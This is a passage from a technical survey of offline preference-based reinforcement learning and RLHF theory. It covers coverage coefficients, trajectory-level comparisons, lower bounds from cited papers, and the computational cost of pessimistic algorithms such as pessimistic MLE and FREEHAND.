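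A larger class makes realizability more plausible but weakens the guarantee, because the bracketing number grows and so does $C_r$, which is a supremum over the whole class. Suppose labellers compared only responses A and B, and the target policy always gives response C. If some reward in the class agrees with the truth on A and B but undervalues C, the denominator is zero and $C_r$ is infinite. If every reward in the class instead makes C worth the average of A and B, then $C_r=1/2$ with A as the reference. The data are the same in both cases, so the target is covered in the second case only because of the assumption about how rewards generalize.

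A very flexible class allows little generalization. When $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}=\mu_1$, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under $\mu_0$. If the class contains all functions, the coefficient can be of the same order as this bound, which can be very large for long responses.

Developers can't compute $C_r$ from the data because its definition contains the true reward. For linear rewards, the norm $\|u\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}$ bounds $C_r$ without using $\theta^\star$, so they can compute that bound for a given target policy. For other classes, they could bound $C_r$ by letting $r^\star$ range over $\mathcal G$ as well, but they would then have to maximize a ratio over pairs of reward functions, and if those functions are neural networks, they couldn't be sure they had found the maximum. The supremum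 in $C_r$ also includes rewards that the labels have already ruled out, although the proof needs the inequality only for a reward that remains in the confidence set, so a policy can do well even when $C_r$ is infinite.

### Classes where pessimism succeeds or fails

The size of a reward class can be a poor predictor of how much data a learner needs. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies this question for rewards that are either 1 (acceptable) or 0 (unacceptable). For each training prompt, a reference policy generates $k$ responses, and labels show which are acceptable. On a new prompt, the learner sees $k$ fresh responses and must select an acceptable one. The true reward belongs to a known class. On every prompt, the reference policy gives an acceptable response with probability at least $\gamma$, so when $k is large enough,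 the $k$ responses almost always include an acceptable one.

In the simplest example, there are infinitely many prompts with two possible responses, A and B. Response A is always acceptable, while B may or may not be, independently for each prompt. Selecting A whenever it is available requires no data, but the bracketing number is infinite, so a bound like Theorem 1 would be useless. Fitting a reward can fail because a reward that matches every training label may still rate B as acceptable on all new prompts. This reward ties A with B, and the tie-break may select B even if B is never acceptable. Pessimism selects A because some reward in the confidence set rates B as unacceptable.

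In another of their reward classes, responses are numbered from 1 to $2p+1$, and each prompt has its own cut-off, with only the responses up to and including it acceptable. Suppose the reference policy gives the last acceptable response half the time and the first unacceptable one the other half. The pessimistic rule considers all rewards that fit the training labels and accept at least one candidate, then selects a candidate that all of these rewards accept. Here it selects the lowest-numbered candidate, which is acceptable whenever any candidate is.

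By contrast, a learner that fixes a 0-or-1 reward before seeing the candidates does badly on new prompts. Hanneke and colleagues state that its error is at least one half when the cut-off is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $2p$. An exact count, with ties broken at random, gives a lower bound of $1/2-1/(4p)$, which is close to one half for large $p$. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learned rewards with more than two values could avoid such failures. In this class they can, because a score that decreases with the response's number always leads to a correct selection. The example is therefore weaker evidence against ordinary reward models, whose scores are real numbers, than against 0-or-1 rewards.

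Pessimism fails when the first example has one exception, a single unknown prompt on which A and B swap roles, so that B is always acceptable and A may not be. Suppose the training labels have not revealed the exception. On a new prompt with both candidates, only A is acceptable under one surviving reward, and only B is acceptable under another, which places the exception on this prompt. No response is acceptable under every surviving reward, so the pessimistic rule cannot select one, even though always choosing A would be wrong on at most one prompt.

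This failure depends on taking the worst case separately for each prompt. FREEHAND and pessimistic MLE instead take the worst case of a policy's average over prompts. Under any surviving reward, the policy "always choose A" fails on at most one prompt, so its worst-case average is high unless that prompt is common. A rule based on averages would therefore succeed on this class if the prompt frequencies were known.

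Hanneke and colleagues replace pessimism with a tournament. They train a predictor to pick the acceptable response from pairs in which exactly one is acceptable, use it to compare all candidates with each other, and select the one with the most wins. If the predictor is right on all such pairs, every acceptable response beats every unacceptable one and therefore has more wins than any of them. Hanneke and colleagues prove that some learner succeeds on a class exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which the class allows every combination of choices of the one acceptable response in each pair. It is 0 for the class in which A is always acceptable and 1 for the class with the exception.

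These results don't transfer directly to offline RLHF because they assume noiseless labels that show whether each response is acceptable, whereas human comparisons are noisy and reveal only differences between responses. Hanneke and colleagues leave learning from preferences with real-valued rewards as an open problem. One difficulty they identify is how to measure the quality of the reference policy, since the probability $\gamma$ of an acceptable response has no obvious counterpart in that setting.

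## When people compare whole trajectories

People often judge a robot's route or a chatbot's long conversation as a whole. A trajectory $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$ records the state and action at each of $H$ steps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller prefers $\tau^1$ to $\tau^0$ with probability $\sigma(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0))$, where $r(\tau)$ is the reward of the whole trajectory. This reward is often a sum of per-step rewards, but it need not be. For example, one false step invalidates a proof, however good the other steps are.

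### Linear rewards with summed features

Zhu and colleagues assume that each step earns $\langle\theta,\phi(s_h,a_h)\rangle$, so a trajectory earns $\langle\theta,\psi(\tau)\rangle$ with $\psi(\tau)=\sum_h\phi(s_h,a_h)$. Comparing two trajectories is then like comparing two responses whose features are $\psi(\tau^1)$ and $\psi(\tau^0)$. The fit, the covariance and the ellipsoid carry over, and Theorem 5.2 gives the familiar guarantee

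$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2R\,\big\|\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi^\star}[\psi(\tau)]-v\big\|_{M^{-1}},\qquad M=\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I.$$

The algorithm has to know the transition probabilities, because a policy's average summed features depend on which states it visits.

The radius $R$ contains $\kappa$, which is now much larger. If each step's reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$, the gap between two trajectories can reach $2HLB$, and $\kappa=2+e^{2HLB}+e^{-2HLB}$. With $LB=0.1$, so that a single step hardly matters, the numbers are:

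| Steps $H$ | Largest gap | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 57 |
| 50 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 485 million |

(The lemma behind Theorem 5.2 omits the growing exponential, which would put $\kappa$ between 2 and 3. This must be a misprint, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so $\kappa$ is at least 4.) *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes the same exponential growth in its own bound when the total reward grows with $H$. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, the total stays bounded and $\kappa$ does not grow.

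The largest gap is also far from typical. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, left and right, and left earns 1 more than right. If the actions in the data were chosen at random, the largest possible gap is 20, but the gap between two trajectories has a standard deviation of only 3.2. Most comparisons are therefore informative, and an analysis that used the slope at each actual gap should give a much better bound.

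### Coverage per step and per trajectory

FREEHAND, the algorithm that keeps every reward with a high enough likelihood, draws one trajectory of each pair from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the other from $\mu_1$. There are two natural ways to measure how well such data cover a target policy $\pi$. Per-step concentrability is single-policy concentrability with visits counted separately at each step:

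$$C_{\mathrm{st}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_{0,h}(s,a)}.$$

Per-trajectory concentrability compares the probabilities of entire trajectories:

$$C_{\mathrm{tr}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu_0(\tau)}.$$

Here $d^\pi$ denotes probabilities under the target policy. Both conditions restrict only $\mu_0$. The learner knows $\mu_1$ and can use it as the reference distribution, so $\mu_1$ doesn't have to cover the target policy.

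With that reference, FREEHAND's coverage coefficient $C_r$ is at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$, as it was for single responses. The numerator of $C_r$ is an average error over pairs with one trajectory from the target and one from $\mu_1$. Its square is at most the mean squared error over those pairs, which is at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ times the mean squared error when the first trajectory is drawn from $\mu_0$ instead.

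The two measures can differ greatly. In the left-right example, consider the target policy "always left". The policy that collected the data chooses left with probability $1/2$ at each step, so $C_{\mathrm{st}}=2$. But it chooses left 20 times in a row with probability $2^{-20}$, so $C_{\mathrm{tr}}=2^{20}$, or about a million. In general, if it chooses the target's action with probability $1/C$ independently at each step, then $C_{\mathrm{st}}=C$ and $C_{\mathrm{tr}}=C^H$. Proposition 2 of *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* states this gap, although its printed proof uses a different example, in which $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is infinite.

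$C_r$ can be small even when $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is huge. If every reward in the class is a sum of per-step rewards, the errors at different steps are independent in the left-right data, and a direct calculation gives $C_r\le\sqrt{H/2}$. For 20 steps, this bound is 3.2, whereas $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$ is 1,024. The required number of comparisons is proportional to $C_r^2$, so the additive structure reduces it by a factor of about 100,000.

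### When per-step coverage is not enough

Other datasets with the same per-step coverage are useless. Theorem 2 of *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* states that for any $C>1$ and $H\ge2$ there is a $\mu_1$ such that every algorithm has an expected suboptimality of at least a constant times

$$\min\{C-1,\,1\}$$

on some problem with $C_{\mathrm{st}}\le C$. The number of comparisons does not appear, so the error remains however much data there is. The theorem holds even if rewards are sums of per-step rewards.

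For $C=2$, the proof's example has one state and two actions, left and right, and only the actions in the last two steps matter. Half the trajectories the learner sees end with left then right, and the other half end with right then left. One candidate reward gives 1 for each left, and the other gives 1 for each right.

| Last two actions | Share of the data | Return if left earns 1 | Return if right earns 1 |
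|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Left, right | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every trajectory in the data has a return of 1 under both rewards, so every label is a fair coin flip and the learner cannot tell the rewards apart. Any policy's expected losses under the two rewards add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 under one of them. The paper's proof gives a weaker bound of 1/2. Per-step coverage is good, because each action makes up half the data at each step. But $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is infinite, because the best trajectory never appears in the data.

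Pessimism doesn't help here. Whichever reward is true, the confidence set contains both rewards, and the worst-case value of any policy relative to the data is at most zero. FREEHAND can therefore at best match the data's return of 1. This is consistent with FREEHAND's guarantee, since $C_r$ is infinite for the optimal policy.

Theorem 3 considers all problems with $C_{\mathrm{tr}}\le C$ instead. For a suitable $\mu_1$, any algorithm's expected suboptimality on some such problem is at least a constant times

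$$\min\Big\{C-1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{n}}\Big\}.$$

FREEHAND's bound depends on $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $n$ in the same way when $n$ is large, so no algorithm can remove the factor $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$ for all trajectory rewards at once.

The example behind Theorem 3 is less dramatic than the one behind Theorem 2. For $C\ge2$, a fraction $1/C$ of the trajectories take action 1 at every step, and the rest take action 2 at every step. The reward is $1/2+x$ or $1/2-x$ for the all-1 trajectory and $1/2$ for every other. Only comparisons between the two kinds of trajectory give information about the sign of $x$, and they are rare when $C$ is large. This reward is not a sum of per-step rewards, because a trajectory that takes action 1 at 19 of 20 steps has reward $1/2$, the same as one that never takes it. The example shows that poor coverage increases the amount of data needed. It does not separate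 the effect of per-trajectory coverage from that of per-step coverage, because the data's per-step coverage of the all-1 policy is also $C$.

### What a Markov data source adds

Later work does obtain guarantees from per-step coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie showed in 2025 that learning from trajectory totals then costs at most a polynomial factor in $H$ more than learning from per-step rewards. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine the cost more precisely. They first study data in which each trajectory has a single noisy score whose mean is its total reward. With exact function classes, their algorithm has a suboptimality of order

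$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{st}}}{n}}$$

up to logarithms. Doubling $H$ from 20 to 40 multiplies the required number of trajectories by 16, while $2^H$ grows by a factor of a million.

Their algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), repeats two steps. It first chooses a per-step reward and an estimate of the current policy's future returns. These must fit the scores and be consistent from each step to the next. Among the choices that meet both conditions, it favours estimates that give the policy a low value relative to the data. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated returns. The final policy follows one of the policies from these rounds, chosen at random, for a whole episode.

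Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound of order $H^2/\sqrt n$ with $C_{\mathrm{st}}\le2$, so the factor $H^2$ is necessary. Their example has two actions and one state per step, so there are no transitions to learn. A score between 0 and $H$ can have noise of order $H$, so the data determine each action's effect only to within about $H/\sqrt n$, and $H$ such errors add up to $H^2/\sqrt n$. The required number of trajectories grows like $H^4$, whereas the best known lower bound they cite for per-step rewards grows like $H^3$.

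For comparisons, Ren and Xie replace the fit to the scores with logistic regression on pairs of trajectories, and the main term of the bound keeps the same dependence on $H$, $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ and $n$. The bound also has constants that depend on the comparison model, and they treat these constants as fixed. But returns range from 0 to $H$, so the smallest slope of the sigmoid shrinks exponentially in $H$, and the constants probably contain an exponential like the one in $\kappa$.

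This positive result seems to contradict Theorem 2, which also assumes additive rewards and good per-step coverage. The assumptions compare as follows.

| | Theorem 2 of *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Preference guarantee of Ren and Xie |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Sum of per-step rewards | Sum of per-step rewards, each from 0 to 1 |
| Label | One comparison per pair | One comparison per pair |
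| Source of trajectories | Any distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ | One Markov policy for both trajectories |
| Coverage | $C_{\mathrm{st}}\le C$, for $\mu_0$ only | $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ finite, for that one policy |
| Function classes | Unrestricted algorithm | Reward class contains the truth; value class nearly closed under one-step updates |
| Error as $n$ grows | Stays constant | Falls like $1/\sqrt n$ |

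The results do not conflict, because the third row rules out the example. A Markov policy chooses each action from the current state alone. In the example the state never changes, but the last action is always the opposite of the previous one, so the policy must remember what it did. A Markov policy with the same per-step frequencies would choose left or right with equal probability at each step, regardless of earlier actions. An eighth of the comparisons would then be between left-left and right-right, and labellers would prefer the better one 88% of the time. The example has only two candidate rewards and $\mu_0=\mu_1$, so it could satisfy all the other conditions.

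The Markov property helps because it stops errors at different steps from cancelling systematically. Suppose a candidate reward is wrong at individual steps but gets the total nearly right on almost every trajectory in the data. Given the state $s_h$, what came before step $h$ is independent of what comes after, so the earlier errors cannot vary to offset the later ones and must have nearly the same sum, $g_h(s_h)$, on almost every route to $s_h$. The error at step $h$ is therefore close to $g_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-g_h(s_h)$. This approximation involves only one transition, so per-step coverage ensures that it also holds on average under the target policy. The $g$ terms cancel when the errors are summed over steps, so the target policy's total error is small too.

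If both trajectories come from the same Markov policy and rewards are additive, working out the constants gives $C_r\le H\sqrt{2C_{\mathrm{st}}}$. For $H=20$ and $C_{\mathrm{st}}=2$, the bound is 40, much less than 1,024. The coverage factor in FREEHAND's guarantee is then polynomial in $H$, though $\kappa$ can still be exponential.

Real datasets can easily violate the Markov assumption. Pooling trajectories from two policies, one that always goes left then right and one that always goes right then left, produces the dataset in the example, even though each policy is Markov. A human driver who remembers the last turn can cause the same problem.

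Adding the history to the state makes any behaviour Markov, but it also changes $C_{\mathrm{st}}$. In the example, $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ becomes infinite because the data never contain two left actions in a row. In text generation, the state is normally the prompt plus all the text so far, so the last state and action determine the entire trajectory. $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ then equals $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, and replacing one with the other gains nothing.

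Additive rewards are also essential. Ren and Xie study an "all-success" objective, where a trajectory earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Even with deterministic transitions and $C_{\mathrm{st}}\le2$, any learner has an expected loss of at least $\tfrac14(1-n2^{1-H})$ on some problems. With 20 steps, an expected loss below 1/8 requires more than 262,000 trajectories. The task is like finding the combination of a lock when the only feedback is whether it opened. Comparing two failed attempts would not help, since both earn 0. For other ways of combining rewards, Ren and Xie prove polynomial bounds if the outcome preserves enough of the differences between per-step rewards and a form of step-by-step planning still works.

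### Learning the transitions too

FREEHAND assumes that the transition probabilities are known. When they are unknown, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds a confidence set for them. The algorithm builds this set from the observed states in the same way as the reward set, with a separate transition model for each step and one for the initial state. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over every combination of reward and transition model in the two sets.

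Theorem 4 adds a second term to the suboptimality bound:

$$H\,r_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_P^2\,\log(H\mathcal N_P(1/n)/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest trajectory reward, and $\mathcal N_P$ is the largest bracketing number of the transition classes. The coefficient $C_P$ compares a transition model's error on the state-action pairs the target visits with its error on those in the data.

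The factor $H$ comes from replacing the true transitions with those of the model, one step at a time. Each replacement changes a policy's value by at most $r_{\max}$ times the error at that step, and there are $H$ replacements, including the initial state. If the reward at each step is at most 1, then $r_{\max}=H$ and the factor in front of the root is $H^2$, or 400 for 20 steps.

Estimating transitions requires weaker coverage than estimating rewards. A trajectory shows the next state after every action, so per-step coverage is enough, and the learner can use trajectories from both $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The transition term doesn't contain $\kappa$, since the learner observes the states directly. When a language model writes a single response, the transitions are known because each new token is appended to the text. In a longer conversation, the transitions include the user's replies, so the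 learner has to estimate them.

### Comparing single actions

Labellers can also compare two actions in the same state by their long-term consequences. The usual model bases their choice on the optimal future return $Q_h^\star(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acting optimally from then on. They prefer $a^1$ to $a^0$ with probability $\sigma(Q_h^\star(s,a^1)-Q_h^\star(s,a^0))$. A chess coach might compare two moves this way, assuming perfect play afterwards.

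Zhu and colleagues estimate a linear $Q^\star$ from such comparisons and bound the error with the same ellipsoid as before. If the data cover every direction well, the greedy policy performs well without pessimism. If they don't, a lower confidence bound for a policy $\pi$ requires a bound on $Q^\pi$, the return from taking an action and then following $\pi$, but the comparisons give bounds only on $Q^\star$. An action can have a high $Q^\star$ because of later actions that $\pi$ would never take, so a lower bound on $Q^\star$ is not a lower bound on $\pi$'s return.

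One could instead choose, in each state, the action with the highest lower bound on $Q^\star$. The loss would then depend on how well the data cover the optimal action in the states that the *learned* policy visits, which may differ from those the optimal policy visits. Zhu and colleagues leave finding a lower-bound method with provable guarantees for this setting as an open problem.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives up pessimism here and assumes that near-ties are rare. Its algorithm estimates each action's advantage, meaning $Q^\star$ minus the value of acting optimally in that state, by maximum likelihood and picks the action with the highest estimate. The soft margin condition states that for some $\alpha_0>0$ and $\beta>0$, and for every action $a$, step $h$ and $\alpha>0$,

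$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi^\star}\big(0<Q_h^\star(s_h,\pi^\star(s_h))-Q_h^\star(s_h,a)<\alpha\big)\;\le\;(\alpha/\alpha_0)^\beta.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes close calls rarer. With $\beta=\infty$, every inferior action is worse by at least $\alpha_0$.

The proof counts mistakes in the states that the optimal policy visits. For any $\alpha$, the greedy policy can choose an inferior action only if that action is within $\alpha$ of the best or the estimated difference between the two is wrong by at least $\alpha$. The margin condition bounds the probability of a near-tie by a multiple of $\alpha^\beta$. The mean squared error of the estimates is of order $1/n$, so the probability of a large error is at most of order $1/(\alpha^2n)$. Choosing $\alpha$ to balance the two gives Theorem 5, where the suboptimality falls like

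$$n^{-\beta/(\beta+2)}$$

up to logarithms. The rate is $n^{-1/3}$ for $\beta=1$, the usual $n^{-1/2}$ for $\beta=2$, and $1/n$ when there is a fixed gap.

The guarantee requires only partial coverage of the states, namely those the optimal policy visits. Coverage of actions is more demanding because, as with other greedy policies, the data must provide information about every action. It is sufficient for one of the two compared actions to cover the optimal one and for the other to have some chance of being any action. Developers who collect comparisons can arrange this by drawing the second action at random, but they cannot add this randomness to an existing dataset.

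Action comparisons can also avoid the exponential growth in $H$, because $\kappa$ then depends on the range of the advantages instead of the range of total rewards. In a 50-step task with a reward of up to 1 per step, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 50, which gives a $\kappa$ of about $5\times10^{21}$. If advantages never differ by more than 2, because later steps can make up for most mistakes, $\kappa$ is 9.5. However, labellers have to judge how each action would turn out under optimal play, which is harder than comparing two finished trajectories.

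## What the provable algorithms cost to compute

The guarantees for pessimistic MLE and FREEHAND apply to a policy that exactly solves an optimization problem. Finding that policy takes three steps: fitting the reward, computing the lower bound of a given policy, and searching for the policy with the highest bound. With linear rewards on fixed features, the first two steps take little computation, and so does the third if there are few prompts and responses. With general reward classes, all three can take a lot of computation.

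### Fitting and bounding a linear reward

Fitting a linear reward by logistic regression is a convex problem, so it has no local minima that could trap a solver.

The lower bound needs the feature covariance matrix, which for 4,096 features has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. Once a developer has inverted it, each new penalty takes about 17 million multiplications. A language model with 7 billion parameters uses roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, so the penalty adds almost nothing to the computation needed to score a response.

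If developers train the whole network, gradients take the place of features. For 7 billion parameters, the covariance has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, or 200 million terabytes. There is a way around storing it. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradient differences of the $n$ compared pairs. For any difference $u$,

$$\|u\|^2_{M^{-1}}=\frac1\lambda\Big[\|u\|^2-(Zu)^\top\big(ZZ^\top+n\lambda I\big)^{-1}Zu\Big],$$

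and $ZZ^\top$ is only $n$ by $n$. With 100,000 comparisons it takes up 40 gigabytes. But filling it in requires 100,000 gradients of 7 billion numbers each, and the result is accurate only for rewards close to the network that produced those gradients.

Practitioners usually restrict the calculation to a small part of the network. For example, the Laplace approximation uses the second derivatives of the loss to put a Gaussian distribution around the fitted weights. *RewardUQ* (2026) reports that the full matrix of second derivatives is often intractable, so people apply the method to the last layer or to a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. Zhu and colleagues also concede that pessimistic MLE may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network.

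### Searching over policies

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* formulates pessimistic MLE for randomized policies. With $m$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, such a policy is a table of $mK$ probabilities. Its average features are linear in these probabilities, so its value under any fixed $\theta$ is too. The lower bound is the minimum of these linear functions over the confidence set, so it is concave, and standard solvers can find the policy that maximizes it when $mK$ is moderate.

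The sign of the uncertainty term affects how hard the optimization is. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that some online algorithms look for the two policies whose average features differ most in a weighted norm, a step they call intractable. A norm is convex, so maximizing it can involve many local maxima. Pessimistic algorithms avoid this problem because they subtract the norm.

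Zhu and colleagues define the algorithm for deterministic policies, and restricting the search to these policies makes it NP-hard. (A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.) Suppose there are $m$ equally likely prompts, each with two responses. The only nonzero feature of the responses to prompt $i$ is $a_i$ for one and $-a_i$ for the other, where $a_i$ is a whole number. Let $\hat\theta=0$ and $v=0$. The lower bound is then a negative constant times $|\pm a_1\pm a_2\dots\pm a_m|$, where the policy's choice of responses sets the signs. It reaches zero only if some choice of signs makes the sum zero. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the partition problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

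Allowing the policy to randomize removes this obstacle. The policy affects the bound only through the averages of $d$ features, and a standard counting argument from linear programming shows that some optimal policy randomizes on at most $d$ prompts. With 4,096 features and a million prompts, that policy gives a fixed response to at least 99.5% of the prompts.

Because the averaged penalty links the prompts, a solver can't handle them one at a time, but it can reach the solution through a series of problems that do split by prompt. It starts from $\theta_1=\hat\theta$ and repeats two steps:

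1. Find the greedy policy $\pi_t$ for the current weights $\theta_t$, prompt by prompt.
2. Move the weights, within the ellipsoid, in the direction that lowers the value of $\pi_t$.

The final policy follows one of the policies from the $T$ rounds, chosen at random. If no policy's penalty exceeds $G$ and the step size is right, the final policy's lower bound is within $G/\sqrt T$ of the best possible. With $G=1$, getting within 0.05 takes 400 rounds. That is quick for a table of probabilities, but for a language model each round would be a complete run of reinforcement learning.

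Penalizing each response separately needs only one round. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the separate norms is at least the norm of the average, so the lower bound remains valid but can be much looser. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely prompts, and on each one the policy differs from the reference by a vector of norm 1 in an independent random direction. The separate penalties average $R$, while the penalty on the average is about $R/100$. If the policy instead changes every response in the same direction, for example by making them all longer, the two penalties are equal.

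### When the responses are text

Even with separate penalties, finding the exact best response to a prompt is impractical for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. The network computes the features from the whole response, so the best first token depends on all the later ones, and there is no general shortcut. The greedy policy requires the same search, so the difficulty doesn't come from pessimism.

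A practical compromise is to use best-of-n sampling and score each candidate by its estimated reward minus its penalty. The guarantee still holds relative to any other rule for choosing among the same candidates, because one can treat the list of candidates as part of the prompt. It doesn't cover better responses that the model didn't generate.

Training a policy network against the lower bound is another option, but the bound is no longer concave in the network's weights, so training may stop at a policy far from the best. The lower bound is still valid for that policy because the confidence set gives valid lower bounds for all policies at once. A developer can compute the trained policy's lower bound $\hat J(\hat\pi)$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's true value relative to the reference is at least that high, apart from sampling error in the average features. If $\hat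 J(\hat\pi)$ is lower than the target policy's bound by $\varepsilon$, the guarantee relative to the target weakens by only $\varepsilon$.

### Why FREEHAND's last step is hard

A policy's worst case over FREEHAND's confidence set is again a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave in the trajectory probabilities, whatever the set's shape. There are still two difficulties.

The inner minimum is hard to compute when the reward model is a neural network, because the confidence set is then a non-convex region of weight space. Computing a network's likelihood shows whether it belongs to the set, but there is no formula for the member that rates a policy lowest. Finding that member is a separate training problem, and training is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

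Errors in this inner search are more dangerous than errors in the search over policies. Any reward the inner search finds gives the policy a value at or above the true minimum, so an incomplete search overestimates the lower bound. A policy optimizer will then tend to favour policies with large overestimates, which is overoptimization again, with the computed lower bound as the proxy.

The other difficulty is the number of possible histories. The reward for a trajectory can depend on everything that happened in it, so the best action can depend on the whole history up to that step. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore searches over history-dependent policies. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, there are about $5\times10^{25}$ possible histories before the last action, and the policy needs action probabilities for each.

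The paper calls this step "computationally hard in general" but gives no proof or citation. Kang and Oh describe the version with unknown transitions as an intractable three-level optimization over policy, reward and transitions, also without a proof.

Computing FREEHAND's policy is NP-hard when trajectory rewards are unrestricted. Suppose each of $H$ steps offers two actions, "true" and "false", and a trajectory earns 1 if its actions satisfy a given logical formula in $H$ variables and 0 otherwise. If the reward class contains only this reward, the actions chosen by FREEHAND's policy form a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, and finding such an assignment is NP-hard. This example shows that planning for arbitrary trajectory rewards is hard. It doesn't show that pessimism makes planning harder, because the confidence set contains a single reward, which leaves no uncertainty to be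 pessimistic about, and the greedy policy is just as hard to find.

If rewards are additive and linear and the transitions are known, the problem is easy again. A policy's value then depends only on how often it takes each action in each state at each step. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, this gives a concave problem with 200,000 variables.

Computation becomes hard again when the transitions are unknown. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, compare the planning step to solving a robust Markov decision process, where the planner maximizes the worst case over a set of transition models. Efficient methods usually assume that the worst transitions in one state don't restrict those in another, which lets them plan backwards state by state. FREEHAND's likelihood constraint covers all the states at a time step together, so a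 model that fits badly in one state must fit better elsewhere, and the backward method no longer applies.

Robust planning is NP-hard for transition sets of arbitrary shape, but it may not be for the sets that likelihood constraints produce, where the argument for hardness is by analogy.

Viano and colleagues go further and call the algorithms of both papers "not implementable", and they say that people consider robust planning unscalable for language models. "Not implementable" is too strong for pessimistic MLE with frozen features, where the confidence set has a formula, but it is fair for the general algorithm applied to long conversations.

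*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a practical substitute, which replaces the constraint with a penalty of weight $\beta\ge0$ (unrelated to the KL penalty):

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\big[V_r(\pi)-\beta\,\mathcal L(r)\big].$$

Gradient steps alternate between the policy and the reward. Each reward step needs only one trajectory from the policy, one from the reference distribution and one recorded comparison. The printed gradient needs an extra factor of $n$ on the comparison's term to be unbiased. For any fixed $\beta$, adding the constant $\beta(\mathcal L(\hat r)-\zeta)$ to the inner minimum gives a valid lower bound, because the penalty plus this constant is never positive for a reward in the confidence set. But the bound can be loose if $\beta$ is badly chosen, and it is valid only if the inner minimization succeeds. The paper does not prove that the gradient steps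 converge.

### Oracle efficiency

Since even ordinary policy learning can be NP-hard, theorists often use a weaker standard called oracle efficiency. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it makes only a few calls to a routine for a familiar problem, such as regression, classification or planning, and does little other computation. It can then use heuristics that already solve the familiar problem well in practice.

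*Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) achieves this for contextual bandits with observed losses. Each of the $N$ records contains a context $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and its loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and 1. The learner knows the probability $\mu(a\mid x)$ with which the logging policy chose action $a$ in context $x$. The oracle solves cost-sensitive classification. It takes a cost for every action in every context and returns the policy in a given class with the lowest total cost.

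Without pessimism, one call is enough. The usual estimate of a policy's loss is

$$\hat L(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,\ell_i,$$

which corrects for how often the logging policy took each action. It is a sum over records and linear in the policy, so the oracle can minimize it directly.

An earlier pessimistic method adds a penalty proportional to the square root of the sample variance of the terms in this sum. The square root ties all the records together, as the norm of average features does in pessimistic MLE, so the objective is no longer a cost that the oracle accepts. Wang and colleagues replace the variance with a "pseudo-loss",

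$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x_i)}{\mu(a\mid x_i)}.$$

This penalty is also linear in the policy. Adding it with weight $\beta$ raises the loss of action $a$ in context $x_i$ by $\beta/\mu(a\mid x_i)$, so a single oracle call solves the whole problem. With $\beta=0.01$, the increase is 0.02 for an action that the logging policy took half the time and 10 for one that it took once in a thousand times.

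The guarantee is weaker, however, because the pseudo-loss ignores the size of the losses. Suppose there are ten actions, the logging policy chose among them uniformly, and a deterministic policy has a loss of 0.1 in every context. The variance of its importance-weighted loss is 0.09, but its expected pseudo-loss is 10, so the main term of the bound is about ten times as large as it would be with the variance. In experiments on bandit problems simulated from four classification datasets, the method still beat learning without pessimism in most configurations. Wang and colleagues did not test it with deep networks.

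The pseudo-loss doesn't carry over to offline RLHF because comparisons contain no observed losses to reweight. The penalty is also a problem when there are many actions, because a policy identical to the logging policy has a pseudo-loss equal to the number of possible actions, which is $10^{470}$ for 100-token responses.

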